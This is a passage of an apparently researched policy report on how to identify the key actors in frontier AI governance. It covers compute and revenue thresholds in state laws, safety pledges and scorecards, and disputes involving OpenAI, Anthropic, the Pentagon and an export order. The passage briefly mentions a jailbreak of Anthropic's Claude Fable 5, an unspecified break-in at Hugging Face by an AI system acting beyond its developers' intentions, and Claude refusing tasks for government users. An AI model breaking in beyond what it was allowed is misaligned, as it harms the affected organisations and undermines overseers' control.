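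Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that many of the dangers come from how a company behaves. A spy might steal an important algorithm, an employee might sabotage the security systems, or managers might quietly abolish an internal check. A developer might run hundreds of small models together, none of them above a threshold. They compare an AI company to a bank, whose products can become risky overnight when its procedures fail. Medicines, which regulators approve one product at a time, rarely become more dangerous because of something the maker does after shipping them.

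*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned, warns against general company-level thresholds because they could miss small developers with influential models, such as DeepSeek, and cover huge companies from other industries that are only experimenting with AI. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, agree with the report that compute thresholds, combined with other measures, are preferable for now. Compute is measurable and hard to disguise, and training runs differ so much in size that most developers can easily tell which side of a threshold they are on. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) treats a compute threshold only as a first filter for deciding which models deserve closer examination.

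The objection about other industries is strong against a test of revenue or staff numbers. It is weak against Ball and Ramakrishnan's test, which counts only spending on advanced AI, because a supermarket chain trying out chatbots will not spend $1 billion on developing them. The DeepSeek objection is better, but it applies equally to compute thresholds, since V3 was below all of them. The capability tests that Arnold and Bernardo suggest adding would have caught R1 if someone had run them on it.

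Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their rule would miss dangerous models from developers well behind the frontier, and admit they have no very good answer to that. They worry less that companies would split their spending between subsidiaries to stay under the limit, because courts can already treat such groups as one business, and the trick would be obvious with so few companies involved.

Companies are a better unit for a map than models. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the set of leading companies to change much more slowly than the set of leading models, and the performance rankings support this, since the lead has passed between models far more often than between companies.

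The state laws combine the two approaches. They use a model to identify the company and then regulate much of what the company does, which Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a sensible intermediate step. But the full duties apply only to developers that meet both the compute and revenue thresholds, so a developer that misses either one avoids them. Suppose that each threshold would identify 80 per cent of the developers that matter, and that their mistakes were unrelated. Requiring both would catch 64 per cent of those developers, and requiring either would catch 96 per cent. In practice the two figures would be closer together, because rich companies tend to train large models and so the mistakes overlap. An either-or rule would also cover more companies that don't matter. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside checks on AI companies, suggests a version of this rule, with one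 threshold for general capability and others for particular dangers. Meeting any one of them would be enough.

The three state laws may become a national standard. OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis for one, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, and Maldonado notes that a draft bill in the House of Representatives uses the same definition. She would prefer the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write a definition based on capabilities and update it regularly. The US government is also considering an industry body that would write binding rules for all frontier developers, according to Lawfare. Its membership would depend on the definition it used.

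### Pledges

Companies choose whether to sign a pledge, so a list of signatories shows which companies were willing to commit. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below limits set in advance.

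| Region | Signatories of the Seoul commitments |
|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| China | 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu (now Z.ai) |
| Elsewhere | Cohere, G42, Mistral, Naver, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute |

Inflection's signature on the Seoul list meant very little, because Microsoft had hired its founders and most of its staff two months earlier. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are missing from the list. In December 2024, however, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed separate safety commitments organised by a Chinese industry association. A mapmaker who read only the Seoul list might wrongly conclude that DeepSeek was unwilling to make any commitments.

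The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Commission's August 2025 list had 26 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, complaining that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the list. The Act still applies to Meta, so a regulator who used the list to decide which companies to supervise would wrongly leave Meta out.

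Many of the 26 signatories are small firms little known outside their own countries. Signing placed far fewer obligations on them than on OpenAI, because the safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for companies that develop and deploy frontier models, has a stricter entry rule. Members have to show a commitment to safety as well as technical ability, and existing members have a say in who meets that standard. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. At the end of 2025, xAI, Mistral and all the Chinese developers were still outside it. The membership list is useful evidence of which companies cooperate on safety, but xAI's absence did not mean that its models were too weak to qualify.

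On 9 November 2026 six countries and ten companies signed the newest pledge, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google and Meta did not, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Google leads some of the rankings by computing power and performance, so any map of key actors needs to include it even though it didn't sign. It had also signed the Seoul commitments and the EU code, so its absence from the Paris Call is weak evidence that it is generally unwilling to make promises.

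### Scorecards

A scorecard's makers choose which companies to grade, so they can include ones that would never sign a pledge. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, has a panel of experts grade companies in its AI Safety Index. The table covers the first three editions of each index.

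| Edition | Companies | Entered | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency Index, October 2023 | 10 | AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Inflection, Meta, OpenAI, Stability AI | |
| Transparency Index, May 2024 | 14 | Adept, Aleph Alpha, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, Writer | Cohere, Inflection |
| Transparency Index, December 2025 | 13 | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney, xAI | Adept, Aleph Alpha, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Stability AI |
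| Safety Index, December 2024 | 6 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu | |
| Safety Index, July 2025 | 7 | DeepSeek | |
| Safety Index, December 2025 | 8 | Alibaba | |

For the first edition, the Stanford team chose influential, established companies that made different kinds of models and released them in different ways. Variety is a sensible aim for a study of transparency, and it explains why the list included Stability AI, which makes image generators, but not xAI.

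In 2024 the team changed its method, asking 19 companies to submit reports about themselves and grading the 14 that agreed. That edition therefore had the same weakness as a pledge, in that it covered only companies that chose to take part. In 2025 the team compiled the information itself for companies that did not supply a report, which allowed it to grade companies that disclose very little. A company's score plainly does not indicate how much it matters, since IBM came first that year with 95, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14.

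Some of the departures from the index reflect real changes in the industry. Inflection lost most of its staff to Microsoft in March 2024, and Adept lost its founders and part of its team to Amazon that June. Microsoft also left the index, but it was still training models and had released a large one of its own, MAI-1-preview, in August 2025. A company's absence from the index is therefore not a reliable sign that it is no longer active.

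The Future of Life Institute's selection rule is closer to what a map of key actors needs. For the first edition of its index, it chose the companies it expected could build the most powerful models by 2025, and it included Zhipu to cover leading developers outside the West. It warned that the selection might change as the competition did. So far it has only added companies. DeepSeek entered six months after releasing R1, and Alibaba five months after that. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard run by one researcher, also graded only a handful of companies.

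Short lists are practical because experts have to read a great deal about each company before grading it. But the institute's rule requires predicting which companies will be powerful. In 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were easy choices. The institute also chose Zhipu over DeepSeek, and it was harder to predict that DeepSeek would matter more within two months.

### The lists side by side

The next table compares five of these lists. It leaves out the Paris Call and the state laws' registers, and it uses the December 2025 edition of each scorecard.

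| Developer | Seoul commitments | EU code (August 2025) | Frontier Model Forum | Transparency Index | Safety Index | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 4 |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| xAI | Yes | One chapter | No | Yes | Yes | 4 |
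| IBM | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | 3 |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | 3 |
| Mistral | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | 3 |
| Alibaba | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | 2 |
| MiniMax | Yes | No | No | No | No | 1 |
| Nvidia | Yes | No | No | No | No | 1 |
| Moonshot | No | No | No | No | No | 0 |
| Thinking Machines | No | No | No | No | No | 0 |

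Several other companies appear on just one list. Samsung, Naver and G42 appear only among the Seoul signatories, AI21 Labs and Midjourney only on the Transparency Index, and Aleph Alpha and most of the small European firms only among the signatories of the EU code. Every company in the Frontier Model Forum or on the Safety Index is also on at least one of the other lists.

The 13 developers with scored models in Epoch AI's data for January to mid-August 2026 are a rough test of these lists. The test is demanding because the lists are older than the data. It also leaves out the influence Amazon and Microsoft have as owners of computing power.

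| List | Companies on it | How many of the 13 it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | 20 | 9 |
| Transparency Index | 13 | 8 |
| Safety Index | 8 | 8 |
| EU code, counting xAI | 27 | 5 |
| Frontier Model Forum | 6 | 4 |

By this measure the Safety Index has perfect precision, and only the Seoul list, which has two and a half times as many names, has better recall. Companies were chosen for the index by expected capability, and their consent was not needed. The EU code has the most names and the lowest precision because it is open to any provider of a general-purpose model, however small.

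A high total in the comparison is weaker evidence than it looks because the lists are not independent. Governments invite companies that are already famous, and scorecards grade the companies that governments have invited. Together, the five lists include only 11 of the 13 developers, leaving out Thinking Machines and Moonshot. Thinking Machines was founded only in February 2025, after most of the lists began. But Moonshot had been releasing models since 2023, and by July 2026 its Kimi K3 was the highest-scoring Chinese model in Epoch AI's data.

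## Case evidence on who can change a developer's decisions

The lists described so far mostly name developers, on the assumption that developers make the decisions that matter most. One way to test this is to look at disputes in which someone else tried to change what a developer did. These can show whether an outsider's influence works in practice, which counts of chips or downloads cannot. OpenAI and Anthropic have both had such disputes.

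### OpenAI's board, staff and main investor

On 17 November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, announcing that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had the legal power to do this. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no board seat or vote.

Over the next few days, Microsoft offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. On 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him gave up their seats.

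In November 2023, OpenAI's staff and its investor Microsoft got the board's dismissal of Sam Altman reversed within a week, though neither had a formal say in it. A mapmaker who relied on OpenAI's legal structure would have expected the decision to stand. It is harder to tell whether the staff or Microsoft mattered more. Microsoft's offer of jobs made the staff's threat to leave credible, but the offer would have meant little if nobody had wanted to accept it.

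The case is weak evidence that employees can make a developer more cautious. They were defending their chief executive, and many of them stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

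According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to accept. If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The court noted that using the Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, while the designation treated it as a threat.

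Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do business with it. Within days, agencies including the Treasury and the State Department began removing Claude. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon at about the same time.

The government could replace Anthropic as a supplier, but the company sued rather than drop its two restrictions. The case is good evidence that a state can punish a developer, and much weaker evidence that it can dictate the developer's terms.

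The Pentagon had issued two designations under different laws. In August the California court set aside the first, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The D.C. Circuit left the second in place on 25 September. Its 2–1 appeals ruling, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term and not for its opinions.

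MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that the government had told the appeals court the designations were separate actions. The laws behind them also define the risk differently. The first law concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system. The second covers "any person" who might manipulate one, so it is easier to apply to an American company with no hostile intent.

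The courts also stressed different facts about Anthropic's control over a model it has delivered. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, and cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The D.C. Circuit emphasised the restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. Both accounts can be true, because Anthropic's technical influence over the Pentagon's copy comes from choices it made before delivery. This fits Maas's point that many key decisions come before release.

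Both rulings may still change. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases. Meanwhile, the second designation has remained in effect because the judges refused to suspend it in April. They described the harm as a "relatively contained risk" to one company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

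### An export order that took two models offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, and reported it to Anthropic.

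*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, which he did that day. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios.

On 12 June officials spent hours trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. They then gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. At 5:21 p.m. the Commerce Department sent a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

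The legal basis for the order was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software in the cloud was not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to extend the controls to remote access. According to S&P Global (2026), the official in charge of export controls later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to. But a court challenge takes months, and the letter threatened criminal penalties, so Anthropic complied the same evening.

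Commerce lifted the controls in less than three weeks. In return, DW reports, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. The order's effects have outlasted the shutdown because the resulting agreement gave the government a say over models that Anthropic had not yet released.

The case shows that the US government can reverse an American developer's release within a day, but not that it can stop a developer from training a model. The method would also work less well against an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

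Amazon's role is harder to judge. Herrera and Nolan cite a report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Officials were already unhappy that Anthropic had offered Mythos to about 50 organisations beyond a list they had approved, so Jassy's call may only have brought the order forward. He also told the Treasury Secretary that he was worried about all frontier models, so it is unclear whether he wanted action against Anthropic in particular.

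### What a cloud supplier can limit

Amazon supplies Anthropic with computing power and has invested at least $13 billion in it. As far as is known, Amazon did not use either role to put pressure on Anthropic in June. It gave officials information, which a customer or a rival could also have done. The episode is therefore little evidence of what would happen if a supplier threatened to withhold its chips.

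Microsoft's contract with OpenAI is a better test. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019 and built the supercomputers that OpenAI used to train its models. OpenAI began using Oracle's data centres in 2024 through an arrangement that included Microsoft. That October, Altman said that limited computing power was forcing hard choices between projects. In January 2025, Microsoft gave up exclusivity in exchange for a right of first refusal on new capacity, and OpenAI announced a huge data-centre project with Oracle and SoftBank.

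Microsoft made OpenAI's growth possible but restricted where OpenAI could buy more computing capacity. The restriction lasted only until OpenAI was valuable enough to negotiate a better deal and other suppliers wanted its business. There is no public evidence that Microsoft ever used its contract with OpenAI to stop it from training a particular model.

### The dispute over who decides

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, makes a strong version of the argument that a few companies decide. *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) describes AI as "fundamentally about concentration of power in the hands of Big Tech". It says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Stability AI and Inflection looked like challengers in early 2023, but that two years later the leading players were Microsoft, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, the last two with Big Tech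 backers. It also argues that the industry's faith in ever larger models suits the companies that control the necessary chips, data and staff.

The report's list is better evidence of concentration than of stability. Two of the four challengers had reached the top group within two years. The list is also entirely American, although DeepSeek had released R1 five months before the report came out.

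The same paper argues that suppliers can change a developer's decisions. It concludes from the American antitrust case against Google that "AI startups can't scale or achieve distribution without Big Tech firms' infrastructure", and argues that this is why OpenAI offered to buy Google's Chrome browser when the government asked a court to make Google sell it. Developers do depend on suppliers as a group, but any one supplier has less power over a developer that can go elsewhere. Anthropic, for example, also rents computing power from SpaceX.

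People who think states have the final say over developers' decisions point to June 2026, when President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary testing of frontier models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order created a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* likewise calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

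Some supporters of state authority want it to go further. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government or refuse its business, but does not accept that a vendor essential to military missions may keep control over lawful military uses. Just Security reads the June order differently, as giving more power to both industry and the White House. That is plausible for companies on good terms with the administration, but it fits Anthropic's experience badly.

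Brennan and colleagues also believe that workers and the public can shift the balance of power. They call the industry's power "vastly inflated, contingent, and poised for disruption", citing public opinion, antitrust victories and the companies' heavy losses. The financial part of this argument looks weaker now. They noted that Anthropic was spending billions of dollars more than it earned while investors valued it at $61.5 billion. A year later it had raised $65 billion in a single round, at a valuation of $965 billion.

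The best evidence for workers' power is still the OpenAI letter of 2023. Outside support did less for Anthropic, which lost its appeal although fifteen briefs backed it and only one backed the government. Its supporters included employees of OpenAI and Google, the American Civil Liberties Union and 149 former judges. Judges are not supposed to count supporters, so the loss is weak evidence of whether the same coalition could influence Congress or a company.

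These views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different decisions. The Commerce Department changed who could use a model, the Pentagon changed which company it bought from, and OpenAI's staff changed who ran the company. No outsider clearly changed what a developer chose to train in any of these cases. A list of developers is therefore a reasonable starting point for anyone concerned about training, but it is too narrow for decisions about release. It would omit the Commerce Department and would include Amazon only because Amazon also trains models.

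### Maps of relations

A list also can't show how organisations are connected. In April 2024 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority described a web of more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. In January 2025 staff at the US Federal Trade Commission published a closer study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had gained rights over the developers, such as rights to be consulted, and that the developers had to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services.

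The American study is more useful for judging influence than a count of links, because its staff could demand confidential documents. A count gives a minor sales agreement the same weight as a contract that restricts a developer's choices.

A single link can also mislead if the map does not record the kind of relationship it represents. In 2026, Anthropic had several relationships with some of the organisations around it.

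| Organisation | Relation to Anthropic | Known part in the 2026 disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Investor, cloud supplier | Told officials about the jailbreak |
| Google | Investor, competitor | None as a company; some employees backed Anthropic in court |
| SpaceX | Supplier of computing power, competitor | None |
| Commerce Department | Export regulator | Required licences, then lifted the requirement |
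| Department of War | Customer | Cancelled contracts and designated Anthropic a risk |

A map of investments would correctly show Amazon as one of Anthropic's main supporters, but a reader would not guess from it that a warning from Amazon would help take Anthropic's best model offline. "None" in the table means only that no role is public, since Axios does not name the other companies that called officials in June.

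Another approach is to trace how a decision reaches the people who build a model. A law may start with researchers and pass through policy advisers, lobbyists, legislators and regulators. Inside the company, it passes through compliance staff and executives before reaching the managers in charge of development. Industry standards and employee campaigns enter the process when executives set company policy. A map of these steps helps campaigners see where they could intervene.

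A mapmaker has to decide where the chain of influence starts. Journalists, teachers, professional bodies and religious leaders all shape opinion, but their influence often reaches a developer only when an adviser or lobbyist makes use of it. Leaving them out is defensible if the mapmaker cannot explain how their influence works, but the omission does not mean they have little influence. The mapmaker also has to decide which routes to include, because a map limited to legislation, industry standards and company policy would have missed export controls and military purchasing, the two routes the US government used against Anthropic.

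### AI systems as actors

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes treating some AI systems as a fourth kind of societal actor, alongside people, states and enterprises. The argument is based on what these systems do, and does not claim that they are conscious or should be legal persons. AI systems already screen job applicants, decide on loans and make financial trades with little human involvement. The paper argues that laws which treat AI as a product, a platform or infrastructure overlook this power. Its framework tracks five kinds of power: economic, epistemic (over what people know), narrative, authoritative and physical.

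One objection to listing Claude as a separate actor is that a map of key actors should lead to someone who can answer questions, change course or pay a fine. When Claude refused tasks for government users, the D.C. Circuit attributed the refusals to restrictions that Anthropic had built in. Listing Claude separately could make Anthropic look less responsible for its own choices.

The proposal is more persuasive when a system does something nobody at the developer intended, as in the break-in at Hugging Face. Even then, OpenAI's staff had let training continue despite warning signs. It seems better for a map of key actors to record what an AI system can do under the organisations that train and run it.

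### Influence that causes no dispute

Cases like these are easy to find because someone resisted. When Hegseth met Anthropic in February, he told the company that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Those vendors may have had no objection to the Pentagon's terms, or they may have objected but kept quiet to avoid losing the work, in which case the Pentagon had more influence over them than over Anthropic. Either way, there would have been no ultimatum or lawsuit.

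A collection of disputes can make a powerful actor look weak. Suppose ten companies change their decisions because they know what a government wants, and an eleventh refuses and goes to court. The collection would contain only the eleventh, where the government failed.

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 was nearly a case of influence that outsiders could not see. On 26 June 2026, two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI confirmed that it would first offer the models only to organisations vetted by the government. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that it did so under pressure from the administration and that the news had already leaked. OpenAI said it did not want this to become the long-term norm. If it had changed its plans privately before anyone asked, outsiders would have seen an ordinary cautious launch.

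The Fable order probably made such adjustments more common. A person familiar with the matter told Axios, "Companies will not screw with the White House". Suppliers may have a similar effect, since a developer that expects its cloud provider to object to a plan may never propose it.

The cases also all come from the United States, where lawsuits and journalists bring private disputes into the open. The Anthropic litigation, for example, exposed emails in which a Pentagon official called the two sides "very close" the day after the designation. A Chinese laboratory that delayed a model at an official's request might leave no public record. Case evidence therefore probably understates the influence of governments that companies rarely challenge openly.

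A mapmaker can partly correct for this by recording the powers actors hold as well as when they use them. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again in late June, he reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Even if he never removed an organisation, Anthropic had a reason to consider his likely reaction before proposing another.

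## How quickly the maps go out of date

Maas's November 2023 map already included the main parties to the disputes of 2026. *Advanced AI Governance* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon as developers, and a footnote names the Departments of Commerce and Defense among the US agencies that might matter. The full list of developers has aged less well. It is short and specific and has a known date, so it is a good test of how quickly such lists go out of date.

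The list has 20 names in three groups. Nine are leading firms pursuing AGI: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, Aleph Alpha, Adept, Cohere, Inflection, Keen and xAI. Seven are Chinese: Baidu Research, Alibaba's DAMO Academy, Tencent AI Lab, Huawei, JD Research Institute, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The other four are Microsoft, Google, Facebook and Amazon, large companies that Maas thought might play a growing role in AGI research.

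### The scoring rule

The score depends on how doubtful cases count. Each corporate group counts once, so DeepMind and Google are a single entry and the 20 names become 19. A name is correct if its group appears on a later list of leading developers, even if a different part of the group now does the work. A developer that has changed its name or owner still counts if it continues to train models. A developer that has lost its staff to another company counts only if it appears on the later list in its own right.

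The main comparisons here are with two later lists. One contains the 13 developers with models in Epoch AI's scores for January to mid-August 2026. The other contains the eight companies that the Future of Life Institute chose for their expected capability and graded in its December 2025 Safety Index. Neither is a perfect record of who leads in December 2026, but both are recent and independent of Maas's judgement.

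### What became of the 20 names

| Name on the 2023 list | What became of it | Among the 13 in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Still a leading developer | Yes |
| DeepMind and Google | Google merged its main AI laboratories into Google DeepMind in 2023 | Yes |
| Anthropic | Still a leading developer | Yes |
| xAI | SpaceX bought it in February 2026 | Yes |
| Facebook | The company had renamed itself Meta in 2021 | Yes |
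| Alibaba DAMO Academy | Alibaba's cloud business, not the academy, develops Qwen | Yes |
| Adept | Amazon hired its founders and part of its team in June 2024 | No |
| Inflection | Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff in March 2024 | No |
| Aleph Alpha | Turned in 2024 from competing on large models to helping customers use AI | No |
| Cohere | Sells its own models to businesses | No |
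| Keen | Small research company run by the games programmer John Carmack | No |
| Baidu Research | Baidu develops the ERNIE models | No |
| Tencent AI Lab | Tencent develops the Hunyuan models | No |
| Huawei | Develops the Pangu models and makes AI chips | No |
| JD Research Institute | Research arm of an online retailer | No |
| Beijing Institute for General AI | Research institute backed by the state | No |
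| Beijing Academy of AI | Nonprofit research institute | No |
| Microsoft | Trains its own models and owns a large share of AI computing power | No |
| Amazon | Trains its own models, owns computing power and invests in Anthropic | No |

An organisation marked "No" in the last column may still be important. Amazon and Microsoft would belong on almost any map of key actors, but as owners of computing power, which is a different part of Maas's map.

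### Precision and recall

Six of the 19 groups are among the 13 developers, so the list's precision is 6/19, or 32 per cent, and its recall is 6/13, or 46 per cent. The same six are among the eight on the Safety Index, so measured against the Index, precision is still 32 per cent but recall rises to 75 per cent.

Other measures change the result much more. The next table adds the five developers whose computing power Epoch AI estimated for December 2025 and the makers of the six most popular models on OpenRouter in July 2026.

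| Later list | Companies on it | On the 2023 list | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with scored models, 2026 | 13 | 6 | 46% | 32% |
| Safety Index, December 2025 | 8 | 6 | 75% | 32% |
| Five large users of computing power, December 2025 | 5 | 5 | 100% | 26% |
| Makers of OpenRouter's six most popular models, July 2026 | 5 | 1 | 20% | 5% |

Recall for the same list thus ranges from 20 to 100 per cent. The 20 per cent figure deserves little weight, because OpenRouter attracts an unusual group of users. The 100 per cent figure covers five companies, all American, but it is more informative than it looks, because every company that ranked first on a measure of performance or computing power in late 2026 was on Maas's list. A regulator using the list would have found the very largest developers but missed about half of the wider field.

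With so few names, a single change to the counting rule can also move the score by eight points or more. If Alibaba did not count, because Maas named the wrong laboratory within it, recall against the 13 developers would fall to 38 per cent. If the list included only the ten developers with at least three scored models, recall would be 60 per cent. Counting models instead of companies gives a higher figure of 71 per cent, since the six developers that Maas named made 41 of the 58 scored models.

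The score excludes Maas's hedges, which include the "etc." at the end of the Chinese group in *Advanced AI Governance* and the place for future laboratories. A generous reader could count Moonshot, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai under "etc.", Thinking Machines as a future laboratory, and Nvidia among Maas's chip suppliers. Recall would then be 12/13, with only Mistral missing. The hedges are honest and were worth including, but a regulator cannot use them to identify which companies to contact, and they cannot be proved wrong because they could stand for any company.

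### Errors that were there from the start

A low score for Maas's developer list in 2026 is evidence of decay only if the list scored better in 2023. The best available check on the earlier score is the first Foundation Model Transparency Index, from October 2023, which graded ten companies. Maas's list includes seven of them: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Inflection, Meta and OpenAI. That is a recall of 70 per cent and, because the list has 19 entries, a precision of 37 per cent.

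Recall has therefore fallen from 70 to 46 per cent, while precision has hardly changed. The comparison is rough, because the Stanford team chose its ten companies partly for variety, but it suggests that the low precision has little to do with the list's age. Maas aimed to be inclusive, and a list that includes small research companies and institutes will always have low precision when measured against a list of leaders.

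The age of Maas's list does not explain all of its omissions. Of the seven missing developers, only Thinking Machines did not exist when the review came out in November 2023. Nvidia was 30 years old, Zhipu (now Z.ai) dated from 2019, MiniMax from 2021, and Mistral, Moonshot and DeepSeek from earlier in 2023. Some of these omissions were reasonable, since few people could have known in 2023 how important DeepSeek would become.

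The age of Maas's sources explains part of the problem. For the leading firms, *Advanced AI Governance* cites a *Financial Times* article of 13 April 2023, published a week before Google announced that it was combining DeepMind with Google Brain. For the Chinese group, it cites a July 2022 report by Hannas and colleagues, published before Moonshot and DeepSeek existed. When the review appeared, the article was about seven months old and the report 16 months old.

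The Chinese part of the list is also the most out of date. The list includes one of the five Chinese developers in the 2026 data, compared with five of the eight from elsewhere. One likely reason is that the Chinese part relies on an older source. Another is that Hannas and colleagues were looking for research on general AI, which was a poor predictor of which companies would soon release strong language models.

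Systematic reviews in medicine have a similar delay. These studies search for all the research on a question and combine the results, so they are only as current as their last search. *Are systematic reviews up-to-date at the time of publication?* examined 300 of them and found a median of eight months between the last search and publication. For about a tenth of them, the gap was more than 18 months. A map's age is likewise better measured from the date of its evidence than from its publication date.

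### A market share for the wrong market

The market shares Maas gives for graphics processors, which put Intel first with 62 per cent, show how an error can survive repeated copying. The same figures appear in Verfassungsblog's *Compute and Antitrust* (2022), an article on competition law that Maas cites. It credits a graph to the market research firm Jon Peddie Research. The figures match the firm's results for the third quarter of 2021, which PC Gamer's *Nvidia increased GPU shipments this quarter while AMD and Intel both down* (2021) reported. They were therefore two years old when Maas published them.

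Their scope was a bigger problem than their age. The firm's announcement, *GPU shipments increase year-over-year in Q3* (Dow, 2021), confirms that it had counted only the graphics processors in personal computers, including those built into ordinary processors. Its total of 101 million units came to 125 graphics processors for every 100 computers, because many machines with a separate graphics chip also have built-in graphics.

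A more useful figure in the same announcement is Nvidia's 83 per cent share of separate graphics chips for PCs. AMD had 17 per cent, which leaves nothing for Intel. That figure still excludes the data centres where developers train large models. WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence* puts Nvidia's share of AI chips in 2025–26 at about 85 per cent, but this is a data vendor's estimate, and its closeness to 83 is probably chance.

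The Verfassungsblog article from which Maas appears to have taken the figure covered industrial-scale computing and expressly excluded phones and laptops. The figure did not fit the article because it counted laptops, and a newer number from the same series would have had the same problem. Intel's share did fall by 6.2 percentage points in that one quarter, so any such figure needs a date, but a mapmaker also has to check what the original source counted.

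### What causes the decay

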